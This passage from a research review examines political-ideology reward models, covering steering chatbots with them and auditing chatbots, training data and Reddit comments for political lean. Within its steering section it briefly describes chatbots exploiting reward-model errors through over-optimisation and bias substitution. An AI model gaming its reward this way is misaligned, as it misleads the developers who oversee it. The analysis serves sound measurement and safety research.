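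A language model could create the pairs by rewriting forum comments as chatbot answers, but it might soften the comments' positions. The collection should therefore also contain answers to ordinary users' questions.

Several studies have built parts of this collection:

- Kim and colleagues had ten people, including Democrats, Republicans and independents, rate 21 essays by Llama 2. The average ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's, but 21 essays cannot cover nine issues in several registers.
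- Westwood and colleagues collected 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 language models on 30 topics. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), respondents compared anonymised answers head to head. This is by far the largest set, but it records the slant that people perceived, not the policies that the answers supported.
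- *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) had five annotators label samples of chatbot responses for stance, which is closer to coding positions. Its purpose was to check an experiment on how chatbots respond to users, not to validate an ideology score.

None of these studies compared an ideology reward model's scores on matched forum comments and chatbot answers. A developer could start with the chatbot answers that Westwood and colleagues collected, have people code the positions in a sample, and add forum comments on the same 30 topics.

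## Using an ideology score to steer a language model

The fifth premise is that changing the score changes ideology. This can fail in training even when the score ranks a chatbot's existing answers fairly well. How badly it fails depends on what else affects the score and how much the chatbot's answers vary in those respects.

### What training does to a model's answers

A chatbot trained only to maximise a reward can exploit the reward model's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for the usual penalty on moving away from the original model. Training then maximises

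average reward − β × KL(tuned model, original model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two models' answers differ. It is zero if both models give every answer the same probability. A smaller β allows a larger change.

This objective has an exact solution. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to a prompt, and r(y) the reward for that answer. The best tuned model gives y the probability

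p\*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, rearrange the formula to get r(y) = β log(p\*(y)/p(y)) + β log Z, and substitute it into the objective. For any tuned model q, the objective becomes

β log Z − β × KL(q, p\*)

KL is never negative and equals zero only when q and p\* are identical, so p\* is the single best model. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof, but its β is the inverse of the one used here. In practice, training only approximates p\*.

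The exponential of an ideal pairwise score is proportional to how many times more typical a text is of the right-wing forum than of the other forum. If this score is the reward, the formula implies that training multiplies each answer's probability by this ratio when β = 1 and by its square when β = 0.5. The chatbot's answers come to resemble posts from the right-wing forum, which matches the modest construct exactly.

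The ratio combines topic, position and wording. If all answers to a prompt stay on the same subject, the topic part is about the same for each and cancels through Z. Topic is therefore a smaller problem for steering with specific prompts than for auditing. Differences in wording and emphasis do not cancel, such as whether an answer about violent crime discusses policing or gun laws.

### A score that mixes ideology with hostility

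A simple case shows how far each feature moves. Describe every answer by a list of features x, such as its ideology and its hostility. Assume that these are normally distributed with covariance matrix Σ, and that the reward is a weighted sum, r = w · x. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(w · x/β) gives another normal distribution with the same covariance, and its mean has moved by

Σw / β

In the example below, people have rated ideology and hostility on similar scales, and the two are independent in the original model's answers.

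| | Ideology | Hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Variance among the original answers | 0.2 | 1 |
| Weight in the score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Movement of the average | 0.1/β | 0.5/β |
| Contribution to the gain in reward | 0.05/β | 0.25/β |

Although hostility and ideology have equal weights, hostility shifts five times as far and accounts for five sixths of the gain in reward. Changing β scales both shifts by the same factor, so gentler training does not change their ratio.

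When features are independent, each feature's share of the gain equals its share of the score's variance among the chatbot's own answers. A developer can estimate these shares before training by having people rate a sample of the answers for position, hostility and other features. Forum comments cannot replace the chatbot's answers, because their features vary by different amounts. A polite chatbot's answers may vary little in hostility, in which case formality or emphasis could be the main confound.

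Steering a model with even a perfect ideology score can change its style. If ideology and hostility have a correlation of 0.5 in the original answers, a reward with a weight of 1 on ideology and 0 on hostility moves ideology by 0.2/β and hostility by 0.22/β. Hostility moves too because the reward favours right-wing answers, which also tend to be hostile in this model.

The same problem arises when a developer aims for neutrality. In the earlier example of the mixed score with independent features, a chatbot with an average ideology of −1 and an average hostility of 0 has an average score of −0.5. The change with the smallest KL that brings the average score to 0 moves ideology only to −0.83 and raises hostility to 0.83. A developer who relied on the score would conclude that the chatbot had become neutral, although it was still left-wing and had become more hostile.

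### When the reward rises and the result gets worse

Over-optimisation means that training keeps raising the reward after the result has stopped improving by the developer's real standard. In the first example, a developer might count each point of movement to the right as 1 and subtract a tenth of the square of hostility. The net value is then 0.1/β − 0.025/β². As β falls, the reward keeps rising, but the net value peaks at β = 0.5, returns to zero at β = 0.25 and is negative below that.

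Finding the peak requires a measure other than the reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a separate "gold" reward to find it. The largest gain in the gold reward grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, roughly as the square root of its logarithm. Nobody has a gold reward for ideology, and more forum labels would mainly help a model predict forums.

Training the language model also changes which texts the reward model has to score. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses a simplified setting mathematically and finds that an imperfect proxy can magnify the reward model's errors as the tuned model concentrates on high-reward answers. This matters for a reward model trained on forum comments because chatbot answers already differ from its training data, and tuning favours the answers it scores highest, including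 those it scores highly by mistake.

Removing one known confound may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, 2026) shows that correcting a single bias can redirect optimisation towards correlated ones. In one experiment, a length penalty shortened a chatbot's answers, as intended, but also made the chatbot overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

The Gaussian example, with a third independent feature added, shows a simple version of this for style removal. The new feature is emphasis on guns, with a weight of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5. If the developer removes hostility from the score and trains until the model reaches the same KL from the original model as with hostility included, emphasis and ideology both move 56% further than before, but emphasis now accounts for 71% of the gain in score.

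Lamparth also proves that successful correction, substitution and overcorrection can get identical values for every score computed from a fixed set of audit texts, even with access to the true reward. Tests on texts collected before training may therefore miss substitution or overcorrection, so a developer has to examine the tuned model's own answers.

### An early attempt to make GPT-2 neutral

Liu and colleagues (2021) used an ideology classifier as a reward to make GPT-2's political text more neutral. They collected news articles from ten outlets, including CNN, NPR, Fox News and Breitbart, and labelled each article by its outlet's leaning. They trained and tested the classifier on a balanced set of about 120,000 articles. They removed outlet names but describe splitting the data by article, so the same outlets probably appeared in both the training and test sets.

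They trained two classifiers on these data. One supplied the reward, and the other, which reached an F1 score of 0.984, measured the results. The reward was the negative logarithm of the probability that the first classifier assigned to the more likely side. It was highest, at 0.69, when both sides were equally likely, and fell to 0.11 when either side had a probability of 90%. The method adjusted GPT-2's internal activations during text generation, with a KL constraint to keep the text readable.

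To test the method, the researchers had GPT-2 complete prompts such as "I want to talk about [topic], because". Their main measure was indirect bias, the difference between the distribution of the second classifier's scores for one group of prompts, such as those about immigration, and the distribution for all groups. For prompts grouped by topic, average indirect bias fell by 80%, from 1.94 to 0.38.

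Indirect bias does not show whether GPT-2 leaned left or right, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It would have been zero even if every completion on every topic had scored 0.1, which is strongly liberal. The measure may also reflect topic. Immigration had the highest indirect bias before steering, at 4.27. The researchers attribute this to the subject being contentious, but differences in how much each outlet covers immigration could also have contributed.

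They also asked 170 people to rate completions for bias from 1 (extremely unbiased) to 7 (extremely biased). The table compares unchanged GPT-2, a simple method that replaced partisan words, a reward based on lists of partisan words, and the classifier reward. Indirect bias and perplexity are averages over prompts about gender, location and topic.

| Method | Indirect bias | Human bias rating | Perplexity |
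|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 1.313 | 4.72 | 28.72 |
| Replacing partisan words | 1.170 | 4.38 | 41.29 |
| Word-list reward | 0.631 | 4.15 | 63.67 |
| Classifier reward | 0.339 | 4.25 | 62.45 |

The classifier reward cut indirect bias by 74% and lowered the human rating by 0.47 points, while replacing words lowered the rating by 0.34 points with only an 11% cut in indirect bias. People rated the word-list version as slightly less biased than the classifier version, although its indirect bias was nearly twice as high. (The paper's text gives the word-list figure as 4.25, which conflicts with its table.) Four methods are too few to estimate a relationship between the two measures, but large improvements on the classifier's measure did not bring similarly large improvements in readers' ratings.

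The raters also judged bias rather than ideology, and a text can seem biased without seeming left-wing or right-wing. Their ratings support the claim that the completions seemed less biased, but don't show that the completions moved to the political centre.

Like other middling scores, a classifier probability near 0.5 can mean that a text is balanced or non-political. It can also mean that the text is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. This matters here because perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, about doubled after steering. The researchers computed it with models trained on GPT-2's unchanged output, so the steered text was clearly different from what GPT-2 usually wrote. Readers still found it more readable, with the average rating rising from 4.33 to 4.93.

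Using a second classifier with a different architecture guards against quirks of one network, but not against a confound in the outlet labels, because both classifiers were trained on the same articles. If both relied on house style, they would score text without any outlet's style as neutral.

### Opposing examples from different platforms

*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) steered small chatbots by fine-tuning them on examples, without a separate reward model. The right-wing examples came from Truth Social and the left-wing ones from political forums on Reddit, so the two sets differed in platform as well as ideology.

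Chatbots trained directly on the posts picked up more than opinions. One wrote in lower-case fragments, such as "i think it's necessary", and a chatbot trained to lean left described itself as a libertarian. Agiza and colleagues also had a larger model write a favoured and a rejected answer to each instruction, using the posts only as a starting point. Pairs like these reduce the confound because the same model wrote both answers to the same request.

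The evidence that the steering worked was thin. GPT-4 rated the political lean of the chatbots' answers to five prompts, two of which were identical, and the researchers also gave the chatbots the Political Compass Test. Most of the prompts asked about a party, a politician or the chatbot's own ideology. A chatbot could score well on them by siding with the expected party or politician, without expressing consistent policy positions.

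### Rewarding balance between two anchor answers

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* uses an LLM judge and addresses several of these problems. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. The judge, also Gemini, placed each new answer between these two anchors. Both anchors discuss the same topic and the same model wrote them, so topic and general style should affect the rating much less than they affect a score trained on two forums.

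A reward for balance alone would encourage a chatbot to hedge or refuse. The researchers therefore multiplied the balance reward by a helpfulness reward, with these results:

| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and helpful | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slight lean, helpful | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strong lean, helpful | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Broken output | any | 0 | 0 |

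A helpful answer with a slight lean therefore scores higher than a perfectly balanced evasion. This addresses one of the ambiguities in the GPT-2 reward. Making a model more even-handed can make it less helpful. When the researchers added Anthropic's even-handedness instructions to Claude Opus 4.7, its score for consistent framing rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

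The researchers trained the chatbot Qwen3-14B on about 500 prompts for balanced framing and another 500 for helpfulness. They tested it on 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, by asking it to argue that each was good or bad. GPT-5.5 judged whether the two answers in a pair framed their subjects equally favourably. Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and helpfulness on the same prompts rose from 51.6% to 95.1%.

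Scores from three other language models confirmed the direction of the change in framing. The least favourable scores, from DeepSeek V4 Pro, put consistency at 20.6% before training and 45.2% after. Using several judges reduces the risk that the result reflects one model's biases. But all of them looked for the same 38 rhetorical techniques as the training judge, so they could share any bias in that list. The researchers emphasise that the method needs no human annotation of political lean. This reduces its cost but leaves open whether conservatives and liberals would both see the answers as balanced.

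In another test, which required no judge, the chatbot chose between pairs of policy proposals, and the researchers placed its choices on an axis with simulated politicians. After training for balance, its score moved from −8.1 to −5.0, on a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Donald Trump at 9.7. By this test, the chatbot was still on the Democratic side. This is better evidence of a change in position than a rating of framing is, although the politicians' positions came from another language model's simulations and not from votes.

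The anchors also determine where the centre is. If the left anchor is at −3 and the right anchor at +1, rewarding the midpoint trains the chatbot towards −1. The researchers acknowledge this risk and audited anchors from four models. An LLM judge found 97.6% of Gemini's pairs distinct enough to use, compared with 44.6% of GPT-5.5's, partly because some of GPT-5.5's answers meant to be right-wing were refusals or leaned left. But a pair can be distinct and still have an off-centre midpoint. The researchers have not tested anchors that people wrote and labelled.

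### An adjustable political weight

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) split the reward into parts that a developer can inspect. They converted Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items, such as overstating certainty, and used 89 of them in their experiments. An LLM judge scores an answer on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores. The starting weights come from a language model's rankings of answers according to the constitution.

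One item measures how fully an answer develops liberal arguments, and another measures how fully it develops conservative ones. Unlike a single left-right score, two separate items can distinguish an answer that argues both sides from one that argues neither. To steer the model to the right, the researchers raise the weight on the conservative item and lower the weight on the liberal one by the same amount. This adjustment depends only on the difference between the two items, so it adds nothing to the reward for a balanced answer or for one that argues neither side, and the rest of the reward has to distinguish them.

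The researchers generated several answers to each question, selected the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the chatbot on the selected answers. For political questions, they requested answers of 120 to 160 words with specified levels of support for each side. The answers to each question therefore had similar lengths and the same subject, so a right-wing answer could not get a higher reward by being much longer or about something else.

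The researchers steered three chatbots with between 12 and 20 billion parameters. Another language model, GPT-5.6-luna, judged the results. Raising the conservative weight moved all three chatbots to the right, including on seven groups of topics absent from training, such as abortion, guns and climate. Adjusting the weight could move the chatbots across a range comparable to that of existing models. Scores on general knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable as the weight changed.

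The transfer to new topics is good evidence that training taught the chatbots more than set phrases about familiar issues. But the judge estimated an answer's perceived lean, by predicting whether liberal or conservative Americans would like it better. It also scored neutral and uninterpretable answers alike as 0. Liberal and conservative human raters could check its predictions directly.

The effects of the weights partly overlapped. Rewarding helpfulness more strongly made some chatbots more liberal, particularly Gemma when the conservative weight was high. Gaebler and colleagues also caution that selecting from a fixed pool of answers is a mild form of optimisation. A chatbot trained by reinforcement learning could learn new ways to raise the rubric scores, and behaviour the rubric doesn't cover could change unnoticed.

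### A direction that carries stance, tone and sources

Researchers can also steer a chatbot without a training reward, by changing its internal activations. Tam used the direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets by members of Congress to push the activations of Llama 3.1 8B left or right while it completed 150 prompts. The pushes were 15% to 30% as large as the activations themselves.

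Steering reversed the stance of some completions. The model described Medicare for All as a fairer way to provide health care when pushed left and as "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. Steering also changed the tone and choice of sources. For example, the model described Bernie Sanders as either "a champion of the working class" or "the radical left". It also invented statements by real people who suited the chosen side, including a cost estimate attributed to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks.

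In some of the published examples, steering changed the tone and sources but did not move the stance as intended. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whether it was steered left or right, citing a Democratic senator in one case and medical charities in the other. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, steering left produced a warning attributed to Barack Obama, while steering right produced an argument that a court of 13 would be constitutional. This is roughly the reverse of the usual party positions.

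These results suggest that the direction combines ideology with how partisans write and whom they quote. Tam acknowledges that it is whatever separates the two parties' tweets. One of its components responded to attacks on the administration, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. That component could reflect opposition to whoever was in power, as in the Canadian parliament, rather than a lasting conservative position.

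Removing the direction did not reliably make the model's answers neutral either. Without it, the model took a conservative view of Medicare for All, calling it "a step back for patient care", but still leaned left on repealing Obamacare. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions or re-emerge in later layers. The evidence is a selection of completions that Tam interpreted without independent ratings, so it shows what steering can do but not how often each effect occurs.

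### What would count as successful steering

The studies used very different judges:

| Study | Source of the steering signal | Main evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Classifier trained on outlet labels | Second classifier with the same labels, and 170 human raters |
| Agiza and colleagues | Examples based on posts from two platforms | GPT-4 ratings and the Political Compass Test |
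| *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* | LLM judge with left and right anchors | Other LLM judges and choices between policies |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Weighted rubric scored by the chatbot being trained | A different LLM's prediction of how each side would react |
| Tam | Direction fitted to congressional tweets | The author's reading of completions |

A convincing test needs a judge whose errors are unrelated to the reward's errors. A different network is not enough if it learned from the same labels or follows the same rubric. For a reward trained on Reddit, better options include policy choices like those in the consistency training study, or a measure built from legislators' votes. Researchers would also have to show that such a measure works on chatbot answers.

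Human ratings are the most direct check. The blind coding of policy positions needed for a transfer test would also work here, with answers from before and after training mixed together. Coders should be able to mark an answer as supporting no policy, because otherwise a chatbot that has learned to evade questions will look like one that has moved to the centre.

Researchers also need to measure how much topic and style changed. They could rewrite the tuned chatbot's answers in the original chatbot's style and have people check that the positions are the same. If the reward model's scores then return to their old level, most of the increase came from style. As a control, they could train the same chatbot with a reward for hostility alone, using hostile and calm posts from the same forum. If the control raises the ideology score as much as the main run does, the increase is not evidence that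 the chatbot's positions changed.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used several such controls in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, although they fine-tuned on examples rather than using an ideology reward. They trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers, and repeated the experiment in an academic tone and in a chatbot's usual tone. Judges from three other providers rescored the results, and some tests used forced choices without a judge. Training on right-leaning answers moved the model's answers on most other subjects to the right, and training on left-leaning answers moved them to the left. Tone alone cannot explain these shifts.

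One of their results shows why researchers should test both directions. On prompts designed to elicit hard-right views, the average extremity score was 0.09 for the original model and 0.28 for the model trained on right-leaning economics in an academic tone. On prompts designed to elicit hard-left views, the scores were 0.11 and 0.31. With only the first set of prompts, the trained model would have appeared to move to the right, but it had evidently also become more willing to give extreme answers of either kind.

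The study also found that a model trained to prefer country music, with no policy content in its examples, scored 0.65 on the hard-right prompts. Chatbots may associate cultural tastes with political views strongly enough that rewarding one changes the other. In the Gaussian formula, this corresponds to a covariance between the confound and ideology. A reward that mostly measures platform culture could therefore change a chatbot's policy positions, but the developer would have no control over how far they moved or which other traits also changed.

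## Using an ideology score to audit language models

The fifth premise also has to hold for audits. An auditor who reports that a chatbot leans left is treating a count of scores as a count of political positions, so any systematic error in the scores is reported as a property of the chatbot.

### How classification errors become a finding

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers that take a position, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. A classifier correctly labels 60% of the right-leaning answers and mislabels 10% of the left-leaning ones as right-leaning. It therefore labels 3,000 + 500 = 3,500 answers as right-leaning, and the auditor reports that the chatbot leans left by 65 to 35, even though its answers are evenly split.

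If p is the true share of right-leaning answers, s the share of them that the classifier recognises, and f the share of left-leaning answers that it misreads, then

apparent share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

More answers would not help, because the sampling error around the 35% is already only about half a percentage point.

Comparisons between chatbots can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a second balanced chatbot hedges its right-leaning answers more, and the classifier recognises only 40% of them. Its apparent share of right-leaning answers is 25%, so the audit places it ten points to the left of the first chatbot.

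An auditor who knows the error rates can solve the equation for p:

p = (apparent share − f) / (s − f)

Here the formula gives (0.35 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.5, which is correct. But the error rates must be measured on the chatbot's own answers. Suppose the same classifier recognises 80% of right-wing Reddit comments and mislabels 20% of left-wing ones as right-wing. The formula then gives (0.35 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.25, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. Error rates from news articles can also mislead, because classifiers lose unpredictable amounts of accuracy on new sources.

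### Correcting the count with a human-coded sample

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed a correction that needs no borrowed rates, called design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. The auditor sends a random sample of the audited answers to human coders. In the simplest version, each answer then gets the value

classifier label + (R / π) × (human label − classifier label)

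Labels are 1 for right-leaning answers and 0 for left-leaning ones. π is the probability that the auditor sends an answer to the coders, and R is 1 if the coders labelled it and 0 otherwise. The average of these values estimates the true share of right-leaning answers.

In the example, the auditor has people code 500 of the 10,000 answers, so π is 0.05. About 250 of the 500 are right-leaning, and the classifier missed 100 of those. It also labeled 25 of the 250 left-leaning answers as right-leaning. The human count of right-leaning answers is therefore 75 higher than the classifier's. Dividing 75 by 0.05 gives 1,500, and adding that to the classifier's 3,500 gives 5,000, or 50% of the answers.

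The correction works no matter how bad the classifier is or what causes its errors, because the auditor controls which answers people code. But a bad classifier adds very little precision. The standard error in this example is about 2 percentage points, roughly what the 500 human codes would give alone. If the classifier were right 95% of the time on each side, the standard error would fall to about 1 point.

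The method treats the human labels as correct, so the answers have to be coded as carefully as in a transfer test. To get a result for each topic, an auditor also needs enough coded answers on that topic.

### Preference reward models and paired statements

Researchers have also audited reward models themselves, mostly preference reward models. The best-known example is *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon et al., 2024). Fulay and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. They then scored each statement with three publicly available preference reward models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

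All three reward models gave the left-leaning statements a higher average reward. The gap was wider in the larger models, but the models also differed in training data and method, so size may not be the reason.

Such a gap could come from training on the preferences of left-leaning raters. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They trained three sizes of the language model Pythia on each of four datasets, which covered science questions, Wikipedia entries, common misconceptions and simple facts written by language models. They first removed the few political items they found, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. Of the 12 resulting models, 11 still gave left-leaning statements a higher average reward than right-leaning ones.

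Style might explain the lean. If false statements in the training data and right-leaning statements in the test both contained more words such as "not", a model could penalise both for that reason. Fulay and colleagues tested this by training a simple model that used only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the facts written by language models, so style may explain that case. On the other three collections, its results were not clearly related to those of the larger models. The test does not cover the three preference reward models, which might have scored the left-leaning statements higher because GPT-3.5 wrote them better.

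A regression showed how the lean varied by topic. For each topic, the table gives the extra reward for a right-leaning statement compared with a left-leaning one, calculated by adding the topic's effect to the overall effect. The two columns use different reward scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Topic | Preference reward models | Models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
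| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The preference reward models favoured the left strongly on climate change and the right slightly on taxation. Their average lean therefore depends on how many statements concern each topic. The climate result is also hard to interpret, because a left-leaning statement that agrees with climate science may receive a high reward for being accurate.

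The same pairs would make a good first test of an ideology reward model. A model that detects only the topic would score the right-leaning statement higher in about half of the pairs, even if it identifies subreddits well. A developer could report, for each topic, the share of pairs in which the right-leaning statement scores higher.

### Whose opinions and which values reward models favour

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open preference reward models with survey respondents. Each model scored every possible answer to a survey question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages to compare them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely the scores matched people's answers overall depended mainly on the model. The models were more consistent in how they ranked the groups from closest to least close match, with an average rank correlation of 0.67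 between models.

The groups the models matched best included people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with more extreme political views were among the worst matched. This differs from what Fulay and colleagues' findings would suggest, perhaps partly because the rewards were converted to percentages. If a model's rewards for two answers differ by 0.1, the formula gives 52% and 48%. If they differ by 2, it gives 88% and 12%, although the preferred answer is the same. A model with closely spaced rewards will therefore resemble any evenly divided group, regardless of what that group believes.

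Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They used 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and ranked possible one-word answers by reward. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same preference data, and their top answers were variations of "Freedom" and "Love" respectively.

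The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models gave to these words, before any reward training. Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from both, using identical data and settings, and found that the difference persisted.

This finding concerns achievement and relationships rather than left and right, so it is not evidence of inherited ideology. It does suggest that an ideology reward model, which also starts from a language model, could inherit a political leaning in the same way. Two ideology reward models built on different language models could learn from the same Reddit comments, identify subreddits equally well and still disagree about a chatbot's answers. They would probably disagree most on text unlike the training comments, where training on the labels does least to override what the language model had already learned. A developer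 can measure this disagreement by training several base models on the same comments and repeating the audit with each resulting scorer.

### Counting political documents in training data

Auditors also score the text that language models are trained on. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six datasets used to train OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. In their 2026 revision, they prompted two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, to label each document left, right or neutral. If one model labelled a document left or right and the other labelled it neutral, they used the left or right label.

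Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The left-to-right ratio was 1.7 to 2.6 in the data used for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, and reached 6.3 in the examples later used to teach OLMo 3 to follow instructions.

Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on 2,923 news articles that people had coded. It correctly labelled 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and labelled most of the rest neutral. They conclude that the datasets may contain even more left-leaning text than they counted.

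That conclusion relies on error rates measured on news articles, but the classifier's error rates must be different on web text. It assigned a side to 14% of the neutral news articles. At that rate, it would have assigned a side to at least 14% of the documents in each web dataset, but it did so for no more than about 6% in any of them.

Even a low error rate on neutral documents can distort the totals, because nearly all the documents are neutral. In Dolma 3, the main pre-training dataset for OLMo 3, the classifier labelled 3.84% of documents left and 2.17% right. If it had mistaken 2% of the neutral documents for left-leaning ones, about half of the documents labelled left would be neutral, and the imbalance between left and right would disappear. The classifier did better in a second test, on 145 documents from the pre-training data, but that test left out neutral documents and so could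 not detect this error.

The researchers also ran a check that they describe as independent and free of the classifier. They matched web addresses to 94 news outlets and found that 80 to 86% of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. However, the outlet labels came from the same collection of coded articles that they had used to choose the classifier and its prompt. They counted an outlet as left-leaning if more of its articles were coded left than right, even if most were neutral. By this rule, 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) leaned left, so the result would have been similar if every outlet had supplied the same number of documents. The appendix also describes restricting the check to documents that the classifier had labelled left or right, which would make the check depend on the classifier.

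Labels for documents' positions on eight policies, such as expanding welfare or restricting migration, provide better evidence. A document about migration counts as right-leaning only if it supports restrictions, so its subject alone does not decide the label. Left-leaning positions were more common on all eight policies. GPT-5.4 mini assigned the labels, and about 78% of the positions it reported on 200 hand-coded documents were correct.

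The positions in the data also correlated with the models' answers across the eight policies, at 0.88 on average. This does not show that each model learned its positions from its own data, because the pre-training datasets resembled one another even more closely, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model's answers would therefore also match datasets it was not trained on.

### Congressional phrases and the zero point

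In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) scored chatbots by their use of phrases typical of each party in the US Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "southern border" for Republicans. He had the chatbots write policy recommendations and comments on public figures, then compared their use of these phrases with each party's. Every conversational model's phrase use was closer to the Democrats'.

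To validate the measure, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The results correlated at 0.80 with AllSides's ratings of the outlets. This supports using the phrases to rank large collections of news, but it does not show that a chatbot is balanced if it uses both parties' phrases equally.

One of Rozado's results suggests that a score of zero may not mean that a text is politically neutral. He included one model trained to lean left and another trained to lean right. The left-leaning model used far more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, but the right-leaning model favored Republican phrases only slightly. Rozado suggests that phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday language than phrases such as "balanced budget". If so, ordinary prose would score left of zero whatever its politics.

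A linear probe can err in the other direction, toward the Republican side. In *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a probe fitted to congressional tweets scored Llama 3.1 8B's internal activations for 84 prompts, including one about cooking a steak. Positive scores indicate Republican, and the average was 0.169, about twice the average for Republican tweets (0.080). Yet Tam judged the model's answers balanced. An auditor who relied on the sign of the score would have called the model Republican, though counting congressional phrases would probably have made it look Democratic.

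### A slant score applied to Reddit after ChatGPT

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, scored people's comments instead of a chatbot's answers. They used phrases from the 2021 Congressional Record to score 6.9 million posts and comments in r/politics from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). They concluded that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made liberal users' comments more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative.

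A phrase count that works for a news outlet's entire output may not work for Reddit comments, which averaged 34 words. At least half of the comments scored zero. Wang and colleagues compared their scores with those of seven political text classifiers and described them as broadly consistent, because every relationship was positive and statistically significant. But with 6.9 million observations, even a very weak relationship is significant, and the best classifier explained less than 0.1% of the variance in the slant score, a correlation of about 0.03.

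The main result also depends heavily on the comparison year. Wang and colleagues measured how scores changed between September–November and December–February in the winter of ChatGPT's release, then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier. Their regression coefficients imply these changes:

| Users | Year before ChatGPT | Year of ChatGPT | Difference, reported as the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
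| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Scores hardly changed when ChatGPT came out. Almost all of the reported effect comes from the previous year, when both groups moved towards the centre.

The way the researchers sorted users could have produced that movement. They classified users as liberal or conservative by their average score from June to November 2021, which includes the first three months of the comparison year. Someone who happened to write "gun violence" a few times in that period would count as liberal, and would then probably score closer to zero in December. This is regression to the mean, and it should be strongest for people with few comments. The reported effect was about four times as large among less active users, which Wang and colleagues attribute to heavier use of ChatGPT.

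They also repeated the analysis with earlier, fictitious release dates and found no polarisation. Those tests address existing trends and other political events, but they do not remove the overlap between the sorting period and the comparison year. Sorting users by comments from before June 2021 and rerunning the analysis would be a simple fix.

### Language models as judges

Auditors now mostly use a language model to judge the answers. Rozado also used GPT-4o mini to label policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. This kind of model has not been trained to tell two forums apart, so the forums' jokes and voting habits should affect its judgments less. It can also read the user's question, follow an instruction to ignore the topic, and put refusals in a separate category.

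But the judge's own errors also affect the audit, such as its tendency to rate neutral news as left-leaning. What the judge rates as centrist depends on its training and the wording of its instructions. If its developer updates it, an audited chatbot's scores can change even though the chatbot hasn't.

AI companies use language models as judges in their own evaluations. OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model grades the answers for five faults, including presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully and refusing without good reason. This avoids placing answers on a left-right scale, but it still requires a judgment about what full coverage of each side would look like.

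Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that request the same kind of help from opposite political sides. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether they refuse. Comparing two answers on one topic removes much of the topic confound, as with the paired statements. But it introduces another difficulty, because two equally good answers may differ when the evidence favours one side.

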